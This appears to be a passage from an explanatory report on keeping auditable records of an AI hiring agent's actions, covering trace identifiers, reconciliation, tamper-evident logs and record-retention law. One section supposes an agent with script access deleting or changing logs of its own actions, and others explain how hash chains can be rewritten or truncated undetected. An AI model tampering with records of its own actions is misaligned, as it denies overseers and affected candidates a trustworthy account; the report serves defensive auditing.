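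But the specification only defines how to carry the identifier, and somebody still has to store it. Kludex (2026), who added tracing to MCP's Python library, explains that the library records nothing until the user sets up a tracing product. Without one, an employer and a vendor could exchange identifiers all year and have no records to search.

The July version also removed the session identifier, which previously accompanied every request after the first. An employer that used it to group log entries now needs a substitute. Each request does include the name and version of the calling software, but these don't identify a candidate or a run. For servers that need to connect several calls, the Model Context Protocol recommends an explicit handle. The server issues an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. Any log that keeps the arguments will also keep the handle,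 which helps reviewers. A model working through hundreds of applications may pass the wrong handle, so the harness should check each one.

MCP web requests must now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can log it without opening the message. MCP's own logging feature is deprecated but will keep working for at least a year. The suggested replacement for structured records is OpenTelemetry.

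### The entries for 5 March

Suppose the assessment vendor stores trace-ids and the other outside systems don't. The entries for the rejection might then look like this invented example, in which "trace 4bf9" is short for the full identifier above.

| System | Entry | Time on its own clock | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | First request for the score; no response within 30 seconds | 14:02:11 | Trace 4bf9, application 20617, request A |
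| Agent platform | Second request; no response within 30 seconds | 14:02:41 | Trace 4bf9, application 20617, request B |
| Agent platform | Default score of 0 inserted | 14:03:11 | Trace 4bf9, application 20617 |
| Agent platform | Rejection sent and confirmed | 14:03:19 | Trace 4bf9, application 20617, change 90311 |
| Agent platform | Interview cancelled | 14:03:22 | Trace 4bf9, event 5528 |
| Agent platform | Email handed to the mail server | 14:03:25 | Trace 4bf9, message 7716 |
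| Assessment vendor | Request received; caller disconnected before the lookup finished | 14:03:51 | Trace 4bf9, request A |
| Assessment vendor | Request received; caller disconnected before the lookup finished | 14:04:21 | Trace 4bf9, request B |
| Applicant-tracking system | Status changed to "rejected" by the screening agent's account | 14:03:20 | Application 20617, change 90311 |
| Calendar | Event cancelled | 14:03:22 | Event 5528 |
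| Email | Message sent | 14:03:26 | Message 7716 |

No identifier appears in all five systems, but a reviewer can still join their records. The reviewer can use the candidate's name and the vacancy to find application 20617 in the applicant-tracking system, the application number to find the run on the agent platform, and the run's trace-id to find the vendor's two entries. The platform also stored the event and message numbers, which the reviewer can use to find the matching entries in the calendar and the mail server. Only the agent platform's log shares an identifier with each of the other systems, so if the employer deleted that log before the others, the remaining entries would be almost impossible to connect.

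The joined record shows that the vendor received both requests but its lookup was too slow, which the harness's trace alone could not show. The slow lookup caused both timeouts, and the second timeout triggered the default of zero that led to the rejection.

The entry for the default links the timeouts to the score. Without it, a reviewer would have to infer the connection because, as Nian and colleagues note, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

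Research on systems with several agents also supports recording these links. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compared how well an auditor could identify the agent behind an incident from two sets of records. The agents' standard protocol logs showed what the agents had advertised and exchanged, but not the causal chain to the final consequence. Records that also linked events across systems substantially restored that chain. The researchers' own tool produced these fuller records, so the comparison favours their approach.

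### Why links order events better than clocks

In the table, the vendor's clock runs about 100 seconds fast. A reviewer who sorted all the entries by time would find the rejection at 14:03:20 and the vendor's first entry at 14:03:51. The agent would wrongly appear to have rejected the candidate before asking for the score, a much more serious fault than a badly chosen default.

The links give the correct order without comparing clocks:

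request A sent → first timeout → request B sent → second timeout → zero inserted → rejection sent → status changed

Each arrow means that the event on the left must have come first, either because one program did both things in sequence, as the harness did up to the point where it sent the rejection, or because the second event needed a message from the first, as the change of status did.

Links can leave some pairs of events unordered. Because the vendor never replied, the links don't show whether it received request B before or after the status changed. This doesn't affect the verdict, which depends only on the harness having given up before it rejected the candidate. Clocks are still needed to show, for example, that the rejection happened on 5 March and not a week later, but they shouldn't be used to order events a few seconds apart in different companies' systems.

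### Where the link breaks

A vendor may drop the identifier, because the standard binds only software whose makers claim it complies. Even compliant software starts a new trace if it can't read the header. A service may also replace the identifier on purpose so that outsiders can't use it to connect requests, although W3C asks vendors to do this as little as possible.

Many tracing products also record only a sample of requests to save money. If the vendor's product keeps one trace in a hundred at random, there is a 99% chance that it didn't keep this candidate's. A sample is enough to find slow servers, but answering a complaint about one person requires that person's trace, so action records should never depend on sampling.

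A matching identifier doesn't prove that two records belong together, because W3C warns that a malicious caller can forge colliding trace-ids. The reviewer should check that the action and the application number also match.

Email rarely preserves a technical link between a rejection and a later complaint about it. The candidate may forward the rejection from another account or paste its text into a complaint form, and either can remove the message number. The simplest remedy is to print a reference in the visible text of every rejection, which the candidate can quote in a complaint.

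**Batch imports** might use a single trace-id for a whole file. If the vendor sent its scores in a file of 300 rows, that trace-id would connect all 300 applicants to one another but none of them to the test they took. Each row therefore needs its own application number, and the resulting entry should include the file name and row. An import can also turn an empty cell into a zero, so the original fault could occur here too.

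Copied text needs a visible reference. If a recruiter pastes an agent's interview summary into a report, hidden metadata will be lost, but an application number at the top of the summary may be copied with the text.

**Agents that operate a browser** are the hardest to follow. Such an agent clicks on the applicant-tracking system's pages as a person would. Because the browser sends the requests, the harness's identifier usually doesn't reach the server, which records an ordinary visit by whoever has signed in. One click on "reject all below 60" could also change forty statuses, so one action record would correspond to forty entries. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness store a digest of each screenshot and the parts of the page it recognised. This is useful evidence of what the agent saw but not of what the server did, so the harness should also fetch the new status and the change's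 number after each click.

### Four identifiers and a receipt

The application number survives most of these breaks because both people and programs use it. It's a business key, an identifier that the organisation needs for its ordinary work. It also lasts longer than a trace-id. A candidate who applies in February, takes a test on 1 March and receives a rejection on 5 March would normally have three traces but only one application number.

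It can't replace the others, however, because it doesn't distinguish an agent's action from a recruiter's, or a retry from the original request. An employer needs four kinds of identifier:

| Identifier | What it connects | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Application number | Everything about one application, over months | One application from another |
| Trace-id | All the steps of one run | One run from another |
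| Request identifier | One request and its response | A retry from the original |
| Execution key | All attempts to carry out one approved action | A repeated attempt from a new action |

The execution key prevents duplicates, as in the approval ledger described earlier. A request identifier can't do this because, under the latest rules of the Model Context Protocol, if the connection breaks before a response is complete, the client must send the request again with a new identifier. A server that compared only request identifiers would treat the retry as a new request and might reject the candidate twice.

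Receipts link records across systems that don't store other systems' identifiers. When the applicant-tracking system changes a status, it returns its own number for the change, and the harness stores that number in the action record. This is why change 90311 appears in both logs. A receipt is also better evidence than the harness's note that it sent a request, because the receiving system issues the receipt after making the change. As with scores, the harness should accept a receipt only if it was returned in response to the harness's own request.

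### Access to the vendor's log

The vendor's two entries are useful only if the employer can get them. Singh and colleagues point out that, under the GDPR, a contract with a company that processes personal data on the employer's behalf must allow the employer to audit it. They also suggest that organisations make visibility into how others use their data and services a condition of the contract. A general right to audit would be slow and expensive to use for one complaint, so the contract should be more specific. The vendor should agree to:

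- store the trace-id and application number with every request, including requests that fail
- keep these entries for at least as long as the employer keeps its own
- supply all entries for a given application within a fixed number of days, in a format that a program can read
- state the time zone of its entries and how it sets its clock
- require the same of its subcontractors

The clause on failed requests is the easiest to overlook. Vendors have little commercial reason to keep records of requests that returned nothing, but in the hiring case only those requests matter.

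It's better for an employer to negotiate access to a vendor's records before anything goes wrong. Singh and colleagues observe that provenance records can have onerous consequences for whoever keeps them, and a vendor whose slow server started a problem may be reluctant to disclose that afterward. The records can also clear a vendor, for example by showing that it answered on time and the employer's network lost the reply. To protect other customers' data, the vendor can run the search itself and return only the matching entries.

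### Reconciling 412 rejections with 415

Joining starts from a case that somebody already suspects. Reconciliation compares two complete sets of records to find actions that nobody has noticed.

Suppose the agent platform's log for March contains 412 rejections, while the applicant-tracking system shows 415 under the agent's account. The totals are related as follows:

rejections missing from the agent's log − rejections missing from the applicant-tracking system = 415 − 412 = 3

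At least three rejections therefore lack an action record. The number would be five if two of the logged rejections had never taken effect. Even equal totals would not prove that the records match, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The employer has to match individual entries, preferably by change number.

In this example all 412 match, so exactly three actions lack a record. An investigation might find this:

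| Application | Time of the rejection | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20388 | 9 March, 02:14 | The log's storage was full for ten minutes during a run |
| 20731 | 17 March, 11:05 | A recruiter had reinstated the candidate, and a connector repeated an old request without telling the harness |
| 20902 | 24 March, 16:40 | No run was in progress; somebody had signed in with the agent's credentials |

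The first case requires more storage, the second an execution key, and the third an investigation of who used the credentials. The employer also needs to review all three applications again, because it can't show why the candidates were turned down.

Reconciliation also lets the employer measure action coverage in live use, not only in staged runs. For actions that change another system, that system supplies an independent count. Coverage of rejections in March was 412 of 415, or 99.3%. This method wouldn't work for score requests unless the vendor shared its log, because reading data changes nothing in the applicant-tracking system.

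The method also misses actions that the agent took under a recruiter's account and rejections that were logged but wrong, like the one on 5 March. Entries close to midnight on the last day of the month may fall in different months on different clocks, so the comparison should extend a few minutes past each end of the month. The employer should run the comparison every night, because an unexplained rejection is far easier to investigate the next morning than seven months later.

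### When only the text survives

If the logs are gone, the text the agents wrote may still contain some evidence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing.

A language model produces text one token at a time, after scoring every possible next token. The method shifts those scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding words. A single token reveals nothing, but a longer passage will fit its author's key better than any other agent's. An auditor who has all the keys calculates, for each agent *a* and each position *t* in the text,

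*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊*w*₋₁(*a*))

where *x*(*a*) measures how well one token fits that agent's key and *w* is the number of tokens in the window. The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that passage. A lasting change in the averages marks the point where another agent took over.

In conversations among four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8–86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone managed less than 33%. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to the task, reached 74–84%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having any signature at all.

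Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder. Nian, Cao and colleagues tested three methods of analysis on a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. With the agents' names in the transcript, the methods picked the right agent in 33–54% of cases. When the researchers removed all the names, accuracy fell to 21.5–24.5% with the signatures and 0–4.2% without them. An employer that relied on the signatures would therefore blame the wrong agent about three times in four. Without names, the methods found the decisive step in only 4–15% of cases, even with the signatures.

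The method also requires every agent to add its signature while it writes, and someone to keep a register of the keys. An employer that rents a model usually can't alter its token scores, so the provider would have to cooperate. Heavy rewriting wears away the signature, and the method isn't designed to resist deliberate forgery or removal. It is most useful for long passages that people copy between documents, such as an interview summary that one of several agents wrote.

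This method can't replace logging because a signature identifies only who wrote a passage. It doesn't record inputs, retries, approvals or times, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditable Agents* that nobody can recreate evidence that a system never captured. The method would find nothing for the rejection on 5 March because the email came from a fixed template and the harness, not a language model, supplied the zero.

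## Protecting records from alteration

The entry that explains the rejection, "default score of 0 inserted", exists only in the agent platform's log. The employer controls that log, and the entry is bad for the employer. If someone with access to the database had changed "no response" to "score 0" in September, a reviewer in October would have no reason to doubt the score unless the vendor still had its own entries.

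The agent could also damage the log. An agent with a general-purpose script tool may be able to reach the log files, and it might delete or change them just because it was told to free up disk space.

### Who must be unable to change what

The agent must not be able to change the records of its own actions, or the approvals and execution counts that limit what it may do next. Ordinary permissions can achieve this, and Shah and Kathrotia keep the records, approvals and counts in a store that the agent cannot modify. But they exclude operators who can rewrite the store. This matters for a hiring agent because its operator is the employer, the party under review when a candidate complains.

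Permissions don't protect records from the employer, because someone there administers them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper of digital records from altering or destroying them, so their design aims to expose alterations instead. For the hiring agent, this means that if a recruiter, engineer or administrator changes an entry alone, a colleague should notice. If they all work together to change March's records, someone outside the employer should notice. Many designs meet only the first requirement.

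### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection on four levels. The table uses the example of someone trying to change "timeout" to "score 0" months after the event.

| Level | Protection | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | An ordinary file or database table | It succeeds, and nobody can tell |
| 1. Append-only | The store accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones | The store should refuse it, but an administrator may be able to lift the restriction |
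| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry's digest depends on the entry before | The digests no longer match, unless the person recalculates them |
| 3. Signed | Entries or batches carry a digital signature | The person also needs the signing key |

Of the approaches to agent safety and auditing that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two protected their records in any such way.

The scale's ranking of techniques doesn't account for who controls them. Write-once storage run by another company is only level 1, but it may restrain an employer better than level 3 signatures made with the employer's own key. Its security still depends on correct operation, as Crosby and Wallach point out about commercial write-only devices.

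### A chain of three entries

A hash chain uses the formula

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record, *h*ᵢ is its digest, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same result. The first record has no predecessor, so *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

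The digests in this example are invented and shortened to four characters. Someone has changed the second record from "timeout" to "score 0".

| *i* | Record | Digest in the log | Digest recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First request: timeout | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Second request: ~~timeout~~ score 0 | a94b | 3f02 |
| 3 | Status changed to "rejected" | d810 | 6be5 |

A program that checks the log recalculates each digest in turn. The first one matches. For the second it gets 3f02, but the log contains a94b, so it reports a break at entry 2. If the editor replaces a94b with 3f02, the break moves to entry 3, because the harness calculated d810 from a94b. If the editor then replaces d810 with 6be5, every digest matches again.

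In a longer log, the editor would also have to recalculate every later digest, but a program can do this easily. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recorder handles about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. At that speed, someone could rebuild a log of a million entries in less than half a minute. A chain alone can therefore reveal careless edits, but not those of an operator who rewrites everything from the changed entry onwards.

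Cutting off the end is even easier. If somebody deletes the last hundred entries, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid.

### Signatures, custodians and checkpoints

The remedy is to put something that the editor needs, or something that would expose the edit, out of the editor's reach.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The harness, or a separate signing service, signs a digest with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An engineer who changes the second record can calculate the new digest, 6be5, but can't sign it without the private key. However, an employer that holds the private key can sign the altered chain as easily as the original. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what teams of agents do, gives the keys to separate recorders. The recorders keep them in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of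 a processor that other software on the machine can't read.

A signature also helps even when the employer holds the key, because the employer can't easily disown what it has signed. Suppose the employer signed d810 in March and gave someone a copy. If the employer then signed 6be5 for the same three entries in October, the two signatures would prove that the log had changed.

A separate custodian can receive a copy of every entry as the harness writes it. The custodian has to be independent of whoever might want to change the log. The employer's security department would be a good check on one engineer but not on the employer itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders still have to trust the operator if it runs an append-only log within its own systems. Sending full copies has a serious drawback, because the custodian also receives a lot of personal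 data about applicants.

Checkpoints avoid that drawback because the witness receives only the latest digest. If the employer sends d810 to an outside auditor on the evening of 5 March, any later version of those three entries must also end in d810. The version with "score 0" ends in 6be5, so the auditor would catch it. The auditor doesn't need to see any applicant's name unless there is a dispute.

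Entries written since the last checkpoint have no such protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that an agent producing one event per second, with a checkpoint every 1,000 events, has up to about 17 minutes of exposed history at any time. A hiring agent with a nightly checkpoint would have up to a day. That gives an attacker time to break in and immediately cover their tracks, but by the time an employer first learns of a problem from a complaint 229 days later, a checkpoint would already protect the relevant entries.

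The candidate could also be a witness if the employer printed the digest of the action record in the rejection email, next to the reference number. The candidate would then hold evidence that the employer can't change, and the employer would later have to produce a matching record. The record should include a random value, because otherwise anyone who saw the digest could test guesses about the record's contents.

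These protections work only if someone checks the records. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows that nobody will audit a new entry or checkpoint can tamper with it undetected. The operator can also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for the candidate's lawyer, each with a valid chain. The regulator and the lawyer would discover this only by comparing checkpoints. In Crosby and Wallach's design, every program that submits an entry immediately passes the resulting checkpoint to the auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

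### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Suppose the auditor holds a checkpoint for a log of 1,048,576 records, and the employer wants to prove that the candidate's record is one of them. With a hash chain, the employer has to supply every later record so that the auditor can recalculate the chain to its end. If the chain is built from digests of the records, the employer can send the digests of those later records instead. For a record in the middle of the log, that is still 524,288 digests of 32 bytes each, or about 17 megabytes.

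A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The harness calculates a digest for each record, then a digest for each pair of those digests, then a digest for each pair of pairs, until only one remains. This last digest is the root, and it serves as the checkpoint. With four records, whose digests are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

*H*(*H*(*a* || *b*) || *H*(*c* || *d*))

Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing any record changes its digest and every digest above it, up to the root. To prove that the second record is in the tree, the employer supplies the record, *a* and *H*(*c* || *d*). The auditor calculates *b* from the record, combines it with *a*, combines the result with *H*(*c* || *d*), and compares the final result with the root. The proof needs only two digests because the tree has two levels above the record digests.

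An inclusion proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and each doubling of the log adds one digest. If a candidate complained, the employer could use this proof to show that the candidate's record was in the log without disclosing anyone else's. But the candidate has to get the tree's root from someone other than the employer, who could otherwise build a new tree around a false record.

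Crosby and Wallach tested a version of this structure on 80 million entries from ordinary system logs. A proof for one entry took 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their main advance was a second kind of proof, which shows that a later root includes everything an earlier root did, in the same order. An auditor with the checkpoints for March and October can use it to verify that the employer only added entries between those dates, without reading any of them.

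Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses both kinds of proof. It protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same structure to the actions of AI agents. This shows that the mathematics works at scale, but the system also depends heavily on people checking the logs. Website owners can search them for certificates that someone obtained in their name, and they have a stronger reason to do that than anyone outside an employer has to check its hiring log.

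### Three designs and what they cost

Three published designs apply these techniques to AI systems in quite different ways.

| | *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Training, evaluation and deployment of a model; approvals and waivers; summary data on requests | Each action of an agent, from proposal to effect | Each tool call |
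| Protection | Hash chain | Hash chain, Merkle trees, checkpoints on a public ledger | A signature on each receipt |
| What the tests covered | Whether the software works | Speed, size, cost and four kinds of tampering | Detecting and stopping rule violations; tracing actions |
| Workload | A small example log | Up to 10,000 synthetic events; 38 events from real coding runs | 150 test episodes |
| Time per record | No figure | 47.6 µs (millionths of a second), against 20.3 µs for a plain log | "A few milliseconds" |
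| Size per record | No figure | 512 bytes, against 272 for a plain log | No figure |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* comes with a small Python library that writes each event to a text file and links the events in a SHA-256 hash chain. Its checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. For the hiring agent, such a log would be a good place to record the head of recruitment's approval in January and later prompt changes. It wouldn't contain the two timeouts unless someone added events for tool calls. The paper predicts modest computing overhead but includes no measurements of it.

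Bindschaedler and colleagues have the most thorough tests. Their recorder uses about 48 µs and 512 bytes per event, which is 27.3 µs and 240 bytes more than plain logging. They describe the totals as what the recorder adds, so they overstate its overhead. About one event in a hundred takes much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then builds a tree and signs a checkpoint.

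The tampering tests altered a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With a hash chain alone, the recorder detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's digest. Merkle trees detected those changes too. In another test, the one most like an employer rewriting its own history, a second recorder created a fork, a different but internally valid continuation of the log. The chain and the trees detected none of the ten forks, while comparison with published checkpoints detected all ten. These results follow from the mathematics, so they are better evidence that the software works than that it would withstand a determined attacker.

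Gupta's receipts contain an identifier, the tool's name, digests of the arguments and the result, a time and a signature. Two 32-byte digests and a common 2,048-bit signature would together take 320 bytes. Because the receipt has only a digest of the result, the employer must also keep the result itself. A receipt for the second request would then be useful evidence, because an employer that later claimed the vendor had returned a zero couldn't produce a reply that matched the digest. But the receipt has no field for a purpose, an approval or the source of an input.

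Gupta reports that the receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of episodes, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring. A signature adds no information about what happened, so the improvement presumably came from recording calls more consistently. Gupta doesn't report any attempt to alter a receipt. The paper's figures deserve little weight because its text and results table are inconsistent. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the table, and the time from detection to fix is about six seconds in the text but 9.2 seconds in the table.

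Other measurements support the view that hashing is fast. AuditWeave's chain took about 22 µs per event, 93 times as long as adding an entry to a plain list in memory. Signing takes longer. Crosby and Wallach's software handled 1,750 events per second when it signed a checkpoint for each one and 10,500 when another machine did the signing, so signatures took up about five-sixths of the time. That was on 2009 hardware, and signing once per batch would remove most of the signing time. Nian and colleagues cite the 8.3-millisecond delay of Aegis, which signs and chains its records, as evidence that tamper-evident records add an acceptable delay. That figure also includes scanning each call and checking it against policies, so it gives little indication of how long signing takes.

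For a hiring agent, none of these costs matters much next to the wait for the language model.

### A public ledger or an independent witness

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single organisation can rewrite it. They argue that, of the methods they considered, only this one lets the parties to a dispute avoid agreeing on a witness beforehand. The parties would otherwise have to trust whoever holds the key to a signature, or a timestamping service, which signs a digest together with the time.

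The cost depends heavily on the ledger. For 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a secondary network that settles its transactions on the main one. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices.

The ledger reduces the need for agreement less than it seems to. A reviewer still has to know which account on the ledger belongs to the employer's recorder, which the employer has to announce somewhere else. The reviewer also needs the original records, which aren't on the ledger. If the employer loses or withholds them, the checkpoint proves only that a log existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also accept that write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and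 simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor. They did not test these alternatives.

In the hiring case, an independent witness would do nearly everything a ledger would. The employer and the assessment vendor already have a contract, so they can name a timestamping service in it. The candidate never agreed to that service, but can rely on it as long as it has no reason to backdate a digest for the employer. If the employer worries that a witness might close down or collude, it can use two. A public ledger is more useful between companies whose agents deal with each other without a contract.

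### Missing and false entries

An intact log can still be incomplete. If the harness never records an action, every digest and signature still matches. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this formally and cites an experiment in another preprint with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain would miss any number of such cases, because it only shows whether entries changed after the harness wrote them.

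HANSARD proposes recorders that number every message passing through them, so if number 17 is followed by number 19, a reviewer knows that one is missing. This is only a partial solution, because an action through a channel without a recorder would leave no gap in the numbering. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using special hardware to prove that an unmodified gateway handled the agent's calls, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible. The employer still has to compare its log with the applicant-tracking system's records to find unlogged rejections.

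An entry can also be false from the start. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious program could submit garbage, which their log would preserve. Likewise, Bindschaedler and colleagues promise to protect only the entries written before an attacker takes control of the machine that writes the log.

In the hiring case, the log could have been wrong without any attacker. If a programmer's default had been logged as "vendor returned score 0", the harness would have chained and signed that entry on 5 March, and the auditor would have received a valid checkpoint that evening. In October, the employer could have proved that nobody had changed the entry since, but a reviewer would have needed the vendor's own log to discover that the vendor had never returned a score.

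## How long to keep records and what to delete

The vendor's own log is useful in October only if the vendor still has it. Protection against alteration doesn't prevent the vendor from deleting the whole log on schedule. Whether the log is still there depends on whether anyone considered late complaints when choosing that schedule.

Reviewers need records that last, since they can't predict when a complaint will arrive or what it will be about. Candidates have good reasons to want records deleted sooner, because an action record can contain their application, their test result and an employer's low opinion of them, and most candidates will never use it to complain. The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows an organisation to keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The data minimisation principle limits how much it may collect.

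The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period, so the employer has to choose one and justify it. The deadline for candidates to bring a claim is a much better justification than the chance that somebody might complain one day, which would allow the employer to keep everything forever. The GDPR's right to erasure also has exceptions for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or must keep by law.

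### Statutory periods in the EU and the United States

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically | None; the ability must last for the system's lifetime |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Those logs, if the provider controls them | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
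| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Those logs, if the deployer controls them | The same |
| US federal rule, 29 CFR 1602.14 | Employer | Application forms and other hiring records that it makes or keeps | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| California, section 11013(c) | Employer, including anyone who screens applicants for it | Applications, selection criteria, automated-decision data and other hiring records | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
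| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Deployer and developer | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | Three years, from the decision for deployers and from the record's creation for developers |

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists three uses for the logs under Article 12: detecting risks, letting the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. The list doesn't include answering a rejected candidate. The duties to keep logs also depend on who controls them. If the employer's agent runs on a vendor's platform, each company could plausibly claim that the other controls the log, so the contract should settle who keeps it. The duties cover only logs that the AI system generates, not those from the calendar or the mail server.

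None of this applies to hiring agents yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes recruitment. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards.

Even after December 2027, a private employer's existing agent will fall under these duties only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The agent in the hiring case has been in use since early 2026, so it could run for years with no duty under the AI Act to keep logs. An agent whose model and harness change every few months probably won't stay exempt for long, but it is easy to dispute whether a change is "significant."

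The European Union also gave its AI Office the power to order companies to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. According to Cooley, the office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with exceptions for some sectors. The office's power to impose fines expires five years after an infringement, which is ten times the minimum period for keeping logs.

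The US federal rule, in eCFR's *Preservation of records made or kept*, is older and simpler. It covers any record "having to do with hiring", a phrase broad enough to include an agent's record of a rejection. But it applies to records that an employer makes or keeps, so an employer whose agent never logged the default zero would have had no record of it to preserve.

California's rules are the most demanding. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) extended the state's retention period from two years to four and added automated-decision data to the records an employer must keep. That data includes anything used in or resulting from the system's operation, or used to customise it for a particular employer. The rules won approval in June 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Department's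 *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), and took effect on 1 October, according to the National Law Review.

The false zero is clearly automated-decision data, because the agent used it. The two failed requests are less clear, since they returned no data. But they are still records the employer created that relate to a hiring decision, so the general part of the rule probably covers them. California also treats anyone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf as an employer, so the assessment vendor may have to keep its own entries for four years.

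Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The National Law Review guide still gave that date in September.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists version identifiers and changelogs as examples of records to keep but doesn't mention traces of individual decisions, so an employer might keep three years of version numbers and delete the evidence of why it rejected applicants. The duties on developers fit the hiring case better. A developer must notify its customers of updates, including changes to default settings, that are likely to materially affect the system's output, and must keep those notices for three years. If the vendor had changed its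 default for missing scores, the notice would show when it made the change.

### What a formal complaint changes

A formal complaint suspends the ordinary retention periods. Once somebody files a federal charge of discrimination, the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) requires the employer to keep all relevant personnel records until final disposition. This means the end of any lawsuit or, if nobody sues, the end of the period for suing. According to FindLaw's *Preservation of records made or kept*, the relevant records include the application forms and test papers of every other candidate for the same position.

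California's duty to preserve records starts when the employer learns that somebody has filed a complaint under the state's employment discrimination law. It lasts until the deadline for a civil action has passed and all proceedings have ended. The California Civil Rights Council includes automated-decision data in the records that the employer must preserve, for the other candidates as well as the complainant. A reviewer who suspects that timeouts affected one group more than another needs the other candidates' records to test the suspicion.

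An email to the employer isn't a formal complaint under either rule, so the candidate's message of 20 October wouldn't start these duties. The employer should still stop deleting records, because US courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and an email from an angry rejected candidate is fair warning of one.

### The rejection on day 229

The retention periods lead to very different outcomes for the hiring case. The table assumes that each rule applied to the rejection on 5 March, although the AI Act's duties start later and Colorado's law covers only decisions made from 2027.

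| Rule | Last day of the minimum period | Position on 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 5 September 2026 | The employer may have deleted the log 45 days earlier |
| US federal rule | 5 March 2027 | The employer must still have its hiring records |
| Colorado | 5 March 2029 | The employer must still have its compliance records |
| California | 5 March 2030 | The employer must still have its hiring records and automated-decision data |

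With a six-month log, the entry for the default zero would be gone before the candidate complained, but the candidate might still have time to file a federal discrimination charge. In the United States, the deadline for filing is 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law, as in many states. Under the 300-day deadline, the candidate rejected on 5 March would have until 30 December 2026 to file, with 71 days left.

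The federal one-year rule fits this deadline reasonably well, because the employer may not delete records until 65 days after the last day for filing a charge. The danger is that an employer or vendor operating in several countries will apply one retention period everywhere. If it chose six months, the figure in the AI Act, it would breach the US rule by September. Six months is also only a minimum in the EU, where the period has to suit the system's purpose. If an agent rejects people, its logs need to last at least as long as those people can challenge the rejection.

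### What the logging standards require

Two unfinished standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it. Once the EU formally recognises prEN 18229-1, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment.

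An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires a system to make related events traceable to one another where this is feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. The technical documentation must justify which events are logged, explain any privacy constraints and include a retention policy. It must also specify what happens when the log runs out of memory. That requirement might have prevented the gap on 9 March, when a full disk left a rejection without an action record.

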